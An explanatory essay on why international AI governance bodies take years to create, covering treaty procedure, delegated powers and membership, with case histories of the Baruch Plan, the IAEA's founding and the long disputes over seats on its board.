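# Why international AI governance bodies take years to create: the bargaining over their powers and membership

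## How states create an international body, and what they must agree on

An international body is an organisation or standing panel that several states set up together, with its own rules for membership and decisions. One example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Artificial intelligence has a few such bodies, and the best known is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of forty experts who review the evidence on what AI can do and what harm it may cause. The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Under its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel writes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".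 It cannot compel anyone to act, and it has no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's data.

No other international body has that right over AI development, though some governments would like one to. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission urged UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards for the most advanced AI models and enable verification, meaning checks, by inspection or other means, that states keep their commitments. The call did not ask members to commit to creating the institution. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, listed the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, among the countries that had not signed.

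An international body that studies AI exists, but one that would inspect it has only been proposed in an appeal. This is partly because of the procedure states follow to create such bodies, and partly because of what they have to agree on in the process.

### From proposal to working body

Anyone can propose an international AI body. In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI suggested an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for "superintelligence", and the UN Secretary-General soon backed the idea, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The literature review *International AI Institutions* counted forty-nine proposals for new institutions. Nobody can block a proposal, but a powerful state can make clear early on that it will not take part. In September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN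 Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

Before governments can negotiate, they usually need a mandate, a formal decision that allows the negotiation to begin and defines its subject. ("Mandate" can also mean the decision that defines what a finished body may do.) States take this first decision in an existing forum, such as the General Assembly or a meeting of the members of an older treaty, and the forum's rules determine who can block it. Many forums follow a consensus rule, under which a decision passes only if no participating state formally objects. One government can then indefinitely hold up a negotiation that all the others want. Where a majority is enough, objectors can be outvoted, but they can still stay away from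 the talks.

Diplomats next draft the founding agreement, the treaty, statute or resolution that creates the body and fixes its powers. Any delegation can slow this work by contesting the wording, and negotiators usually resolve such disputes by making the text vaguer. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, gives an example in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel, so they settled for a loose text that left open how its rules of procedure would be written. This let them reach agreement sooner, but the dispute was still unresolved when the panel began.

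The United Nations' *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions* defines adoption as the formal act that fixes the form and content of a treaty's text. Adoption does not yet bind anyone to the treaty. At a treaty conference, two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt a text unless the states have chosen another rule, and they often choose consensus.

Signing a treaty does not usually bind a state to it. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains that a state which signs "subject to ratification" takes on no positive obligations under the treaty and must only refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat its purpose. The state is bound by ratification, its final consent, which it usually gives after approval at home. A foreign minister may have negotiated and signed the treaty, but in many countries parliament can still block it, and in the United States two thirds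 of the senators present must approve it. There is generally no deadline for ratification, so a government can take credit for signing a treaty and leave it unratified for decades without breaking any rule.

The treaty enters into force and becomes binding once it has the required ratifications. Negotiators choose this threshold, and their choice affects how easily individual states can block the treaty. The United Nations handbook gives a range of examples. The 1967 refugee protocol needed six states. The statute of the International Criminal Court needed any sixty, so no single country could prevent it from taking effect. The 2006 agreement on tropical timber called for twelve producer countries with at least 60 per cent of the producers' votes and ten consumer countries with 60 per cent of the world's imports, which kept it from starting without the big traders. The 1996 treaty banning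 nuclear tests has the strictest condition of these, requiring ratification by every state listed in its annex. Any one of those states can keep the treaty out of force by not ratifying it, and it has still not entered into force.

Even when states reach the threshold for a treaty to enter into force, doing so takes time. States adopted the agreement on marine life in the high seas on 19 June 2023. The United Nations recorded that it met the conditions for entry into force on 19 September 2025, and it became binding on 17 January 2026, two years and seven months after adoption. Some treaties shorten the gap through provisional application, in which a state starts to follow the rules before the formalities are complete. The state can usually stop whenever it wishes.

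After a treaty enters into force, its members must still agree on a budget, appoint a director, hire a secretariat (the permanent staff who carry out a body's decisions) and adopt rules of procedure. Large contributors can delay this by withholding money, and any member can delay it if appointments need consensus. Blocked appointments can also disable a body that has worked for years. An article in The Conversation gives the example of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, once among the most successful international mechanisms for settling trade disputes, which stopped functioning because the United States refused to endorse new judges.

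### Treaty or resolution

States did not have to sign or ratify a treaty to create the UN's AI panel, because the General Assembly, where each UN member has one vote, can set up a body by resolution. The Assembly decided in September 2024 that there should be a panel and adopted the founding resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The experts first met in March 2026, about a year and a half after the decision in principle.

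A resolution does not need unanimity either. On 25 November 2026, a committee of the Assembly approved another draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The United States and the European Union had objected, which would have blocked the draft under a consensus rule.

A General Assembly resolution is fast because it does not need ratification, but for the same reason it cannot bind states. An obligation in international law normally requires a state's consent, which the state gives through ratification. The UN Charter lets the Assembly make recommendations to governments, but its decisions are binding mostly on matters inside the UN, such as the budget and the creation of its own subsidiary bodies. The Assembly can therefore appoint forty experts and ask the UN's staff to support them, but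 it cannot give an inspector the right to enter a data centre in a country that has not agreed.

The Assembly can close a body it has created or cut its funding. The panel's resolution directs the UN to support the panel "within existing resources", invites voluntary donations for the rest, and leaves the renewal of its terms to a later review. A treaty is harder to undo because each member has to withdraw under the treaty's conditions.

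The UN Security Council is an exception because it can adopt resolutions that bind every member state. It has used them to create bodies with powers to compel states, including the inspectors it sent to disarm Iraq in 1991. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a resolution that other members support. Creating a compulsory AI inspectorate this way would require both the United States and China to agree, or at least abstain.

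### The powers a body may hold

Political scientists call it delegation when states hand a task or a decision to a body that can act without asking each of them. A government may give up almost nothing or a great deal by delegating. The table lists the powers states can delegate, from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What the body does | An existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Convene | Brings states together to talk | The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days |
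| Assess evidence | Reviews research and reports on it | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Recommend standards | Proposes rules that states may ignore | UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, with its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI |
| Set binding rules | Makes or changes rules that members must follow | The meeting of the parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which can tighten limits on listed chemicals by vote |
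| Inspect | Sends its own staff to check on the spot | The International Atomic Energy Agency |
| License or punish | Grants or refuses permission, or imposes penalties | The International Seabed Authority, which issues contracts to explore for minerals on the international seabed; the UN Security Council, which imposes sanctions |

This order is rough, because an inspectorate may have no authority to write rules and many bodies hold several powers at once. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, both promotes nuclear technology and inspects it. *International AI Institutions* instead sorts AI proposals by function into seven models, including joint research and benefit sharing, and discusses whether AI would need a hybrid of several.

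Still, there is a break between the third row and the fourth. A government can ignore a report or recommendation it dislikes. From binding rules onwards, members agree in advance to accept actions by the body that they may not want. That commitment is a large part of what researchers call the depth of an agreement, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would do without it. Breadth is the number of states an agreement includes. The AI panel belongs in the second row. The verification that leaders called for in September 2026 would belong in the fifth if it meant inspection.

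### Who belongs, who decides

States must first agree on who can join. A body may be open to every state or only to a group that shares values or has relevant technology, and it may also seat companies and civil society beside governments. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* predicts that AI will need all of these arrangements for different tasks, and argues that narrow coalitions can sometimes move faster. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says that the inclusivity that gives a universal process its legitimacy also "makes substantive convergence more difficult".

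A large membership cannot supervise daily work, so most big organisations have two organs, a plenary and a governing board (sometimes called a council). Every member state sits in the plenary, which typically meets once a year or less often. Between meetings, the board, a smaller group of states, takes most of the decisions. Designated board seats go to states for their capabilities or contributions, such as having the most advanced industry or paying the most. Elected seats go to states that win a vote of the plenary, usually with a share for each region. More states want each kind of seat than can have one. States with the technology tend to prefer designated seats, and other states tend to prefer elected ones.

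States must also agree on how to count votes. Each state may have one vote, or votes may be weighted, as in the timber agreement, where producers hold different numbers of votes. Decisions may require a simple majority, two thirds, or consensus, which lets any member block them. The rules may also give a few named members a veto.

Deciding what role to give people who do not represent states is especially difficult for AI, because companies build the systems and hold most of the knowledge about them. The article in The Conversation suggests that joint public and private governance may be the only realistic option, but that it fits badly into a system made for countries. So far, companies have taken part indirectly. Nine of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) alongside nine governments. The declaration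 leaves oversight with national authorities, and its signatories promise only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The UN panel's experts serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from the same country or employer. However, four of the forty have their main job at large American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article.

### Why powers and seats come as one bargain

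Negotiators can rarely settle what a body may do separately from who runs it, because a government cannot judge how dangerous a power is until it knows who will use it. Suppose a draft treaty allows inspectors into data centres. Any government with data centres will ask who appoints the chief inspector, who picks the sites and who reads the findings, and above all whether it could stop an inspection it thought hostile. It may accept the inspectors if it has a board seat and some way to block inspections. Without these, it would see the clause as permission for rivals to search its industry.

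American officials have publicly linked the powers of international bodies to their membership. When the UN chose the members of its AI panel, one official said that the United States "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to the influence of authoritarian regimes, and also complained about how the UN had selected the experts, the Inquirer reported. The objection concerns both the power such a body would have and who would share it, so either weaker powers or a different membership might meet it.

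States disputed control of even a panel that can only write reports summarizing published research. Oweke writes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that developing countries wanted governments to have some channel for guiding the panel and a larger part in nominating its experts, while richer countries "fervently opposed" any such channel. States would probably argue harder over control of a body with inspection powers.

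Giving one state a say, however, worries others. Each extra seat dilutes the influence of existing board members, and when one state holds a veto, the others fear that the rules may not apply to it. The Security Council is the clearest example. Its five permanent members accepted a body that can order sanctions and the use of force, on the condition that each could block any such order against itself. The other founding members disliked the veto but accepted it in 1945 because the great powers would not have joined without it.

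## International control of atomic energy: the plan that failed in 1946 and the agency founded in 1957

Less than a year after the great powers had written their veto into the UN Charter, the United States proposed to suspend it for atomic energy. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his negotiator on the subject, asked other governments to create an International Atomic Development Authority, which would own or manage the world's dangerous nuclear plants. Governments never created it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded eleven years later, left those plants in national hands and at first had the right to inspect very little.

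Both designs had to deal with the civil nuclear industry as well as the bomb, because the first steps in making reactor fuel are also the first steps in making a weapon. A country with a civil nuclear industry has therefore already done much of the work towards a bomb.

### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

Baruch's answer came largely from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which a State Department committee and its scientific advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had published in March 1946. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* recounts that the advisers concluded that inspectors sent to check on national nuclear industries "will not be an adequate safeguard". An inspector at a nationally owned plant has to show that somebody is misusing a lawful installation. If only an international authority may run such plants, the inspector's job is much easier, because the existence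 of any other plant is itself a violation. Baruch used this argument in his speech and called an unauthorized plant "an unambiguous danger signal" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

The authority would therefore have owned or managed every nuclear activity that could threaten world security. It would have licensed and inspected safer activities, such as research reactors, and its staff would have had free access to each country. Only the authority could have done research on atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it had to know more than any government to recognise misuse. Uranium and thorium in the ground would have come under its "dominion", a vague word that Baruch's delegation chose because it disliked the report's idea of international ownership of mines.

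Baruch himself added the part on punishment. He wanted penalties fixed in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the authority's plants, and he told the delegates that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". His reason was that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate in the Security Council.

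Many of Baruch's colleagues thought this was a mistake. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, reports that the groups led by Acheson and Lilienthal unanimously opposed sanctions as unworkable. They saw the plan as a warning system in which a seizure would alert other states about a year before the bombs were ready, and those states would then decide what to do. The proposal also reversed American policy, since in 1945 the United States had wanted the veto so that nobody could order its forces into action without its consent.

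In return, the United States offered to stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge of how to make them. It would do so only after the control system was working, in stages that the authority's charter would set, and Baruch gave no dates.

### Which should come first, controls or disarmament

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June by proposing the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Meanwhile, a committee would study how to police the ban and what sanctions to attach. Canada, the United Kingdom, China, Brazil and Mexico all spoke in favour of the American plan that day, according to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946). Gromyko defended the unanimity of the great powers, and in July he said that the Soviet Union could not accept the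 American proposals in whole or in part.

Each side proposed a sequence of steps that put most of the early risk on the other. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign inspectors and given up control of its uranium while the United States still had bombs. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had reassured Americans that all the operating plants would be in the United States during the transition, so the country would be ahead if the system broke down. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs, its only atomic advantage, before inspections began. Truman wrote to Baruch that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. Soviet delegates kept asking exactly when the United States would give up its bombs, and were told only that it would do so once safeguards gave security to all.

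Inspectors with free access would also have revealed how weak the Soviet Union was after the war. Wu cites the historian Adam Ulam, who argued that Soviet leaders regarded Western ignorance of this weakness as one of their greatest diplomatic assets.

The Soviet position shifted slightly. In November 1946, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, Stalin approved a call for permanent international control and "special inspection bodies" after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed reports and periodic inspections of national nuclear programmes. The United States and its allies rejected this as too weak, mainly because it offered almost no way to find plants that a government had not declared.

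A less ambitious plan would probably also have failed, although the attack on the veto made this one easy to refuse. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have abandoned it. In the summer of 1946, while Baruch was still offering to hand over everything, Congress passed a law that forbade sharing even industrial nuclear information until effective safeguards existed.

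### The commission that was to draft the plan

Governments argued over this in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, a group of twelve states that the General Assembly had created in January 1946 by its first resolution. The Soviet Union had agreed to the commission on condition that it work under the Security Council, so any plan the commission produced would be subject to the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

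In October 1946 a committee of scientists found no reason in the available facts to think that effective control was technically impossible, though the Soviet member called the conclusion hypothetical because the Americans had supplied most of the information. On 31 December the commission approved a report based mainly on the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council could not agree on the report and sent the subject back to the commission.

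A second report, in September 1947, contained twenty-one proposals on inspection alone, including procedures for inspectors to obtain warrants to look for hidden plants. This time the Soviet Union voted against, and the Security Council, which had more urgent business, did not discuss the report. The commission had by then written very detailed rules for an authority whose basic principle was rejected by the Soviet Union, an indispensable member. In its third report, in May 1948, the commission admitted the impasse and declined to go into further detail until states agreed on the principles. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the three reports. The General Assembly then endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but the vote was not binding.

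The Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949, after more than two hundred meetings. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. According to Mayhew's *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), the UN dissolved the commission in January 1952 and replaced it with a general disarmament commission.

### From Eisenhower's speech to a working agency

President Eisenhower proposed a different approach to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The nuclear powers would give some of their fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses. His officials had concluded that it was too late to verify whether either side had hidden a stock of bombs, so the proposal did not require anyone to inspect the material that governments kept. If the donations were large enough, the arsenals would slowly shrink.

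Soviet leaders were dismissive at first and wanted a ban on nuclear weapons before anything else. Their foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, also objected that spreading reactors would spread bomb material. Gerard Smith, an American official at the talks, later recalled having to tell his own Secretary of State that Molotov was the better informed of the two. When the Soviets asked how the Americans planned to stop the spread, the best answer Smith's side had was that "ways could be found".

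Despite the Soviet refusal, the United States told Moscow on 1 May 1954 that it would create the agency with or without Soviet participation. Early in 1955 it began drafting a statute with seven friendly states; five of the eight countries were included because they produced uranium. In July 1955 the Soviet Union changed its mind, joined the negotiations and promised the agency 50 kilograms of uranium-235. A month later a scientific conference in Geneva persuaded many governments that cheap nuclear electricity was close, and they expected to need the new agency to get uranium and reactors.

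The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined the drafting group, bringing it to twelve members, and the group wrote most of the statute between February and April 1956. A conference of more than eighty states opened in New York that September. Eighty-one countries adopted the text on 23 October, according to *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Goldschmidt, 1977). *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) reports that seventy signed it three days later. The statute needed eighteen ratifications to take effect, including at least three from the five leading nuclear countries, so no single power could prevent the agency from starting. It took effect on 29 July 1957, nearly three years and eight months after Eisenhower's speech.

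### What the founders left out

Most of the powers that Baruch had asked for were missing from the statute.

| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | IAEA statute, 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The authority owns or manages them | Governments and companies keep them |
| Inspection | Covers all nuclear activity, including a search for hidden plants | Covers what the agency supplies or arranges, and whatever states ask it to check |
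| Violations | Punishment that no state can veto | Loss of the agency's help, and a report to the Security Council, where the veto applies |
| Existing bombs | States dispose of them once controls work | No obligation |

The limit on inspection mattered most. The statute, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), authorises safeguards (inspections and accounting of nuclear material) only when the agency has supplied or arranged the material, equipment or information, or when the states concerned ask for them. A country could therefore join and build reactors with its own resources without ever being inspected. Fischer notes that the only legal duty a state took on by joining was to pay its share of the costs.

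Within that narrow field, the agency's powers were strong. The United States proposed rules modelled on those it already imposed on countries that bought its nuclear technology, and the twelve states accepted most of them. The agency could examine the design of a plant, demand operating records and reports, and send inspectors with access "at all times" to the relevant places, data and people.

India objected to these rules more strongly than any other state. It argued that they would bind countries that needed outside help, while the nuclear powers and countries with their own supplies would escape them. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's atomic programme, particularly objected to giving the agency a say over the plutonium that reactors produce. India regarded its plutonium as its own and planned to fuel later reactors with it. An Indian delegate also warned that industrial countries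 would dominate the governing board and create "a colonial situation" in the atomic age.

The Soviet Union had endorsed strong safeguards in principle in 1955. *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* describes how it nevertheless supported India and other developing countries in opposing them. It had two reasons to side with them: it was competing with the United States for influence in those countries, and it attached no inspections to its own nuclear aid.

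The conference settled the quarrel by dividing control over the plutonium. A state may keep, under safeguards, what it needs for research and for reactors of its choice that it already has or is building. The agency may require the state to deposit any surplus with it to prevent stockpiling. India therefore gained the right to use its plutonium but remained subject to inspection.

The agency had so little to inspect for reasons other than India's resistance. The draft that the United States and its seven partners wrote in 1955, before India joined the talks, already exempted members from inspection unless they accepted the agency's help. The states with the most advanced nuclear industries also did not want those industries inspected.

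### How inspection grew

The founders expected the agency to become the main supplier of nuclear material, which would have spread its inspections along with its trade, but it did not take on that role. Many members of the US Congress preferred that the United States supply other countries directly, so that it could choose the recipients and keep American material away from the Soviet bloc. Buyers found it simpler to deal with manufacturers. The agency handled few large projects, so it had few occasions to carry out the inspections that its statute tied to them.

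The agency's governing board approved the first safeguards rules in 1961. They applied only to reactors with less than 100 megawatts of thermal power, which left out most plants built to generate electricity. The board extended the rules to larger reactors in 1964, and by 1968 to plants that reprocess used fuel or make new fuel. Inspections were increasing, but still deal by deal, mainly because pairs of countries that had agreed on a nuclear sale asked the agency to do the checking in place of the seller.

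The larger change came from outside the agency, through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The treaty obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In 1971 the agency approved a model for the agreements that these states would sign with it. They now came under inspection because they had joined the treaty, whether or not they had ever received help from the agency. Fischer points out that the result resembled the Soviet proposal that the Americans had turned down in 1947. But the Soviet proposal would have covered the United States and the Soviet Union, while the treaty exempts the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers.

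The new system had a serious gap, because inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. Hibbs (2012), in *The Unspectacular Future of the IAEA Additional Protocol*, reports that inspectors in Iraq could visit a limited number of sites at the Tuwaitha research centre, and that after the 1991 Gulf War the agency discovered Iraq had secretly been enriching uranium by three methods, partly in other buildings there. North Korea and Romania had separated plutonium while inspectors were away.

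In 1997 the agency's member states responded with the Additional Protocol, a second agreement that a state can add to the first. The state must declare far more about its nuclear-related activities, and inspectors can check that the declaration is complete by visiting places the state has not declared. They still cannot go anywhere at any time. The protocol made a difference in South Korea, which for years had denied doing undeclared nuclear work and had refused an informal request to see its laser equipment. It began applying the protocol in February 2004, and six months later the agency reported that South Korea had enriched uranium and separated plutonium without declaring either.

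The protocol is voluntary, so states have joined one at a time. Hibbs counted 115 states with a protocol in force in April 2012, fifteen years after its approval, and the number has since passed 140. The 115 did not include several countries with substantial nuclear activities, among them Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Syria. Iran applied the protocol from 2003 to 2006 without ratifying it.

### Did starting narrow work?

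This history can be read as a modest design succeeding where an ambitious one had failed. The IAEA existed within four years of Eisenhower's speech. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty was being negotiated, the agency had rules, inspectors and experience working with governments, so negotiators could name it in the text instead of bargaining over a new body's seats, votes and staff. Having an existing agency also helped after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program. Agreeing on the Additional Protocol took about six years, and founding a new inspectorate would surely have taken longer.

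The other reading is that the agency's design produced little of this growth. Fischer, who spent much of his career at the IAEA, writes in *Looking back* that Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind for the agency, and that none looked likely to be achieved soon when it opened. Few countries ever joined its trade in nuclear material. Comprehensive inspection came fourteen years after the founding, because most states had separately promised not to build the bomb and wanted proof that their neighbours were keeping theirs. The agency gained the right to look beyond declared sites after forty years, and only because inspectors had missed a weapons programme at a site they were visiting.

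The second reading better explains the agency's powers, and the first better explains how quickly it could use them once states had consented. A treaty or a scandal could enlarge the agency only because it already existed, but nothing in the 1957 statute made that enlargement likely. If Iraq's programme had come to light before the IAEA existed, states might have built a stronger inspectorate from scratch or quarrelled over it as they had in 1946, and one case is not enough to tell which.

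Political circumstances as well as ambition differed between the 1946 plan and the 1957 agency, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of ambition. By 1955 Stalin was dead and both superpowers had the bomb, which neither had to give up to join the agency. The IAEA was easier to create partly because it required less of its members, but also because it dealt with a different subject, help for civil nuclear programmes, from which most members expected to gain.

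The agency still has no general power over the arsenals that Baruch wanted to abolish, and this limits what it can get from other states. Hibbs reports that several of the states refusing the Additional Protocol say they will accept no further inspection while the nuclear powers keep their weapons. Their demand is similar to Gromyko's in 1946, when he asked for disarmament before controls, although the Additional Protocol is a much narrower agreement than the Baruch plan.

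## Seventy years of dispute over seats on the atomic agency's board

The states that founded the IAEA also had to decide who would run it. Every member has a vote in the General Conference, but the Board of Governors appoints the director general, recommends the budget and approves the rules under which inspectors work. Governments that expect inspectors therefore care a great deal about who sits on the board.

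Twelve states drafted the rules for the agency's first board in under two months in early 1956. Later negotiators argued for twenty-two years over the latest enlargement. They approved it in 1999, but it had still not taken effect in 2026. Mayhew, who followed the dispute through the agency's archives, took his title from a delegate's 1984 complaint that the question was "making a long and tiresome journey between the Board and the General Conference".

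### The formula of 1956

The American draft of 1955 proposed a board of sixteen, with ten seats for states that contributed nuclear material or technical help and six for states elected by the General Conference. Israel replied that no major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method". In April 1956 the drafting group settled on 23 seats and an even more complicated method:

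- Five seats went to the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", a test that also counted the production of raw material, chiefly uranium. On the first board these were Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.
- The statute divided the world into eight areas. If none of the five came from an area, its most advanced state also received a seat, which brought in Brazil, South Africa, India, Australia and Japan.
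- Two seats went to producers of raw material, from a list of four (Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal), and one to a supplier of technical assistance. No state could hold one of these seats two years running.
- The General Conference elected the last ten members for two-year terms, with regard to fair representation of the areas.

The outgoing board designated the first thirteen members each year, so the General Conference voted only on the other ten.

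Governments disagreed about whether capability should earn a country a seat on the board. Belgium, then one of the main uranium producers, argued that there would be no agency without the producers and that they should have seats "as a right". Denmark saw the producers' seats as "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status", and Burma feared a monopoly. Egypt argued that if superiority in atomic energy was to be the test, countries that claimed it should have to prove it, but the statute never said how they would do so.

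India argued for more elected seats, partly by warning of a "colonial situation". But it was also the first to propose eight areas, and the final list differs from India's only in a couple of names. Because the most advanced country in each area got a seat, India joined the first board by designation rather than election.

The formula was clumsy, but it let the founders finish without ranking the nuclear powers in a treaty, and countries that disliked the result could hope to qualify later. At the founding conference, the Philippines proposed making the three seats for producers and technical suppliers elected, but chose not to press for a vote because it did not want to delay the agency.

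### A promise that nobody wrote down

The ten elected seats included one for each area except North America, which left three "floating" seats that belonged to no area. Africa and the Middle East formed a single area, and several of its governments wanted a second guaranteed elected seat. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria proposed this at the founding conference. Mexico warned that Latin America would then ask for the same, and the proposal failed.

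A South African delegate later told the board why the drafting group had opposed it. The group had an unwritten understanding that one floating seat would go to Africa and the Middle East and two to Latin America, but some governments did not consider themselves committed to it. In the first election, in October 1957, Egypt won the seat reserved for Africa and the Middle East, but Morocco lost its bid for a floating seat. The three floating seats went to Guatemala, Peru and Turkey, which gave Latin America its expected two but left Africa and the Middle East one short. The South African delegate described the result as "a psychological situation of mistrust".

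In 1960 the General Conference asked for an amendment to the rules on board seats. Argentina, worried that Latin America would lose its floating seats, wanted more designated seats instead. The Soviet Union wanted to divide the whole board equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. Iraq and Mexico came up with the version that passed. It provided for twelve elected seats, with three guaranteed to Latin America and three to Africa and the Middle East. Argentina was the only board member to oppose it.

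The General Conference approved the amendment in October 1961, but at the same session it again elected no African country to the board, although one was standing. India called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". As a stopgap, the United Kingdom suggested that two African states attend board meetings without a vote. Some members called this "second-class membership", but Ghana and Tunisia accepted the offer in 1962.

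The amendment took effect on 31 January 1963, according to the IAEA's *Statute*. Two thirds of all members must first accept an amendment through their own procedures, which in September 1962 meant 52 of 77 states, according to the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI.A.3 of the Statute* (1962). The unwritten promise had helped to secure the deal in 1956, but nobody could enforce it, and members voted as they liked in the General Conference. Putting the guarantee into the statute took more than five years from the first election.

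### A second enlargement, decided by vote

The Non-Proliferation Treaty greatly expanded the board's role by having it oversee inspections in most countries without nuclear weapons. Those countries met in 1968 and asked for a broader board. By February 1970, a committee of board members was considering eight competing proposals. Pakistan argued that only the states with nuclear weapons could claim permanent seats. Belgium, no longer relying on its ore to justify a seat, wanted installed nuclear power capacity to count. The British delegate doubted that anyone would ever reach a consensus.

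The board sent five proposals to the General Conference without recommending any of them. The conference adopted one that had grown out of an Italian plan, by 54 votes to 9 with 13 abstentions, and the change took effect on 1 June 1973. Elected seats rose from twelve to twenty-two, Africa became an area of its own, and the special seats for producers and suppliers of assistance disappeared. The number of "most advanced" members rose from five to nine, and West Germany and Italy joined the designated group. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had tried to stop this because it would give Western Europe two more "permanent seats", as Poland called them.

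### Twenty-two years for eight more seats

In 1977, five countries from Africa and Asia asked for another enlargement of the board. Mayhew reports that, by their count, Africa had 25 of the agency's 109 members but only 15 per cent of the board, while the Middle East and South Asia had 16 members and 10 per cent. They wanted five more elected seats for the two areas. The United States replied that technical advancement and financial support should count alongside geography. Niger pointed out that the two areas included the main producers of uranium. The 1956 formula had treated uranium production as grounds for a seat.

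The sponsors cut their request to two seats in 1978 but still could not get consensus. Senegal pointed out that the conference had adopted the previous enlargement by a vote, but members did not vote on this one. For years they passed much the same resolution, asking for further consultations.

Regions resisted partly because a new seat for one of them reduces the share of all the others, even when no region loses a seat. In the 1980s, Spain proposed raising the board from 35 seats to 44 and giving Latin America seven seats instead of its guaranteed six. Chile objected because the region's share would still have fallen, from about 17 to 16 per cent. Shares matter because some board decisions, including the size of the budget, need a two-thirds majority, so states with just over a third of the votes can block them. Belgium said in 1985 that no reform had any chance unless it preserved this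 "blocking third".

In 1984, during the deadlock, the board unanimously recommended another designated seat without discussion. China had joined the agency and was entitled to one. The amendment raised the number of "most advanced" members from nine to ten without mentioning China, but every government could see who the seat was for, and no other country had to give up a turn on the board. China took its seat that year, although the amendment did not enter into force until 28 December 1989. Pakistan said this was the moment to settle the elected seats too, but Canada questioned whether members should reopen that issue so soon after agreeing on China.

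Members also tried to replace bargaining with a rule. In 1988 a working group compared six ways of sharing out seats: by number of states, population, nuclear power, research capability, production of raw material and contributions to the budget. It concluded that choosing any single factor was futile. A group of experts set up in 1995 largely agreed on the criteria for designation, but not on how much weight to give each. A state good at research and a state with many reactors would naturally want different weights, and no formula could resolve that disagreement.

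By 1997 the dispute over the board's size also involved which area each country belonged to. Arab states would not accept Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area before peace in the region. The compromise of 1999 combined a Japanese plan for the seats with a Slovenian safeguard. Before the new seats could take effect, the board and the General Conference would each have to approve, by 90 per cent of those voting, a list placing every member in an area. The General Conference approved the amendment on 1 October 1999, and its president announced that members had resolved "the long-standing problem".

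| Amendment | Designated seats | Elected seats | Whole board | Approved | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First enlargement | 13, unchanged | 10 to 12 | 23 to 25 | 1961 | 1963 |
| Second enlargement | 13 to 12 | 12 to 22 | 25 to 34 | 1970 | 1973 |
| Seat for China | 12 to 13 | 22, unchanged | 34 to 35 | 1984 | 1989 |
| Third enlargement | 13 to 18 | 22 to 25 | 35 to 43 | 1999 | Not yet |

### Why the 1999 amendment is still not in force

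Two thirds of the agency's members must accept the amendment for it to take effect, and the agency keeps gaining members. In August 2007 the amendment had 47 of the 96 acceptances it needed. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) reports that it had 68 of the required 120 by June 2025. Because the threshold rose faster than the number of acceptances, the amendment was 52 short in 2025, compared with 49 in 2007.

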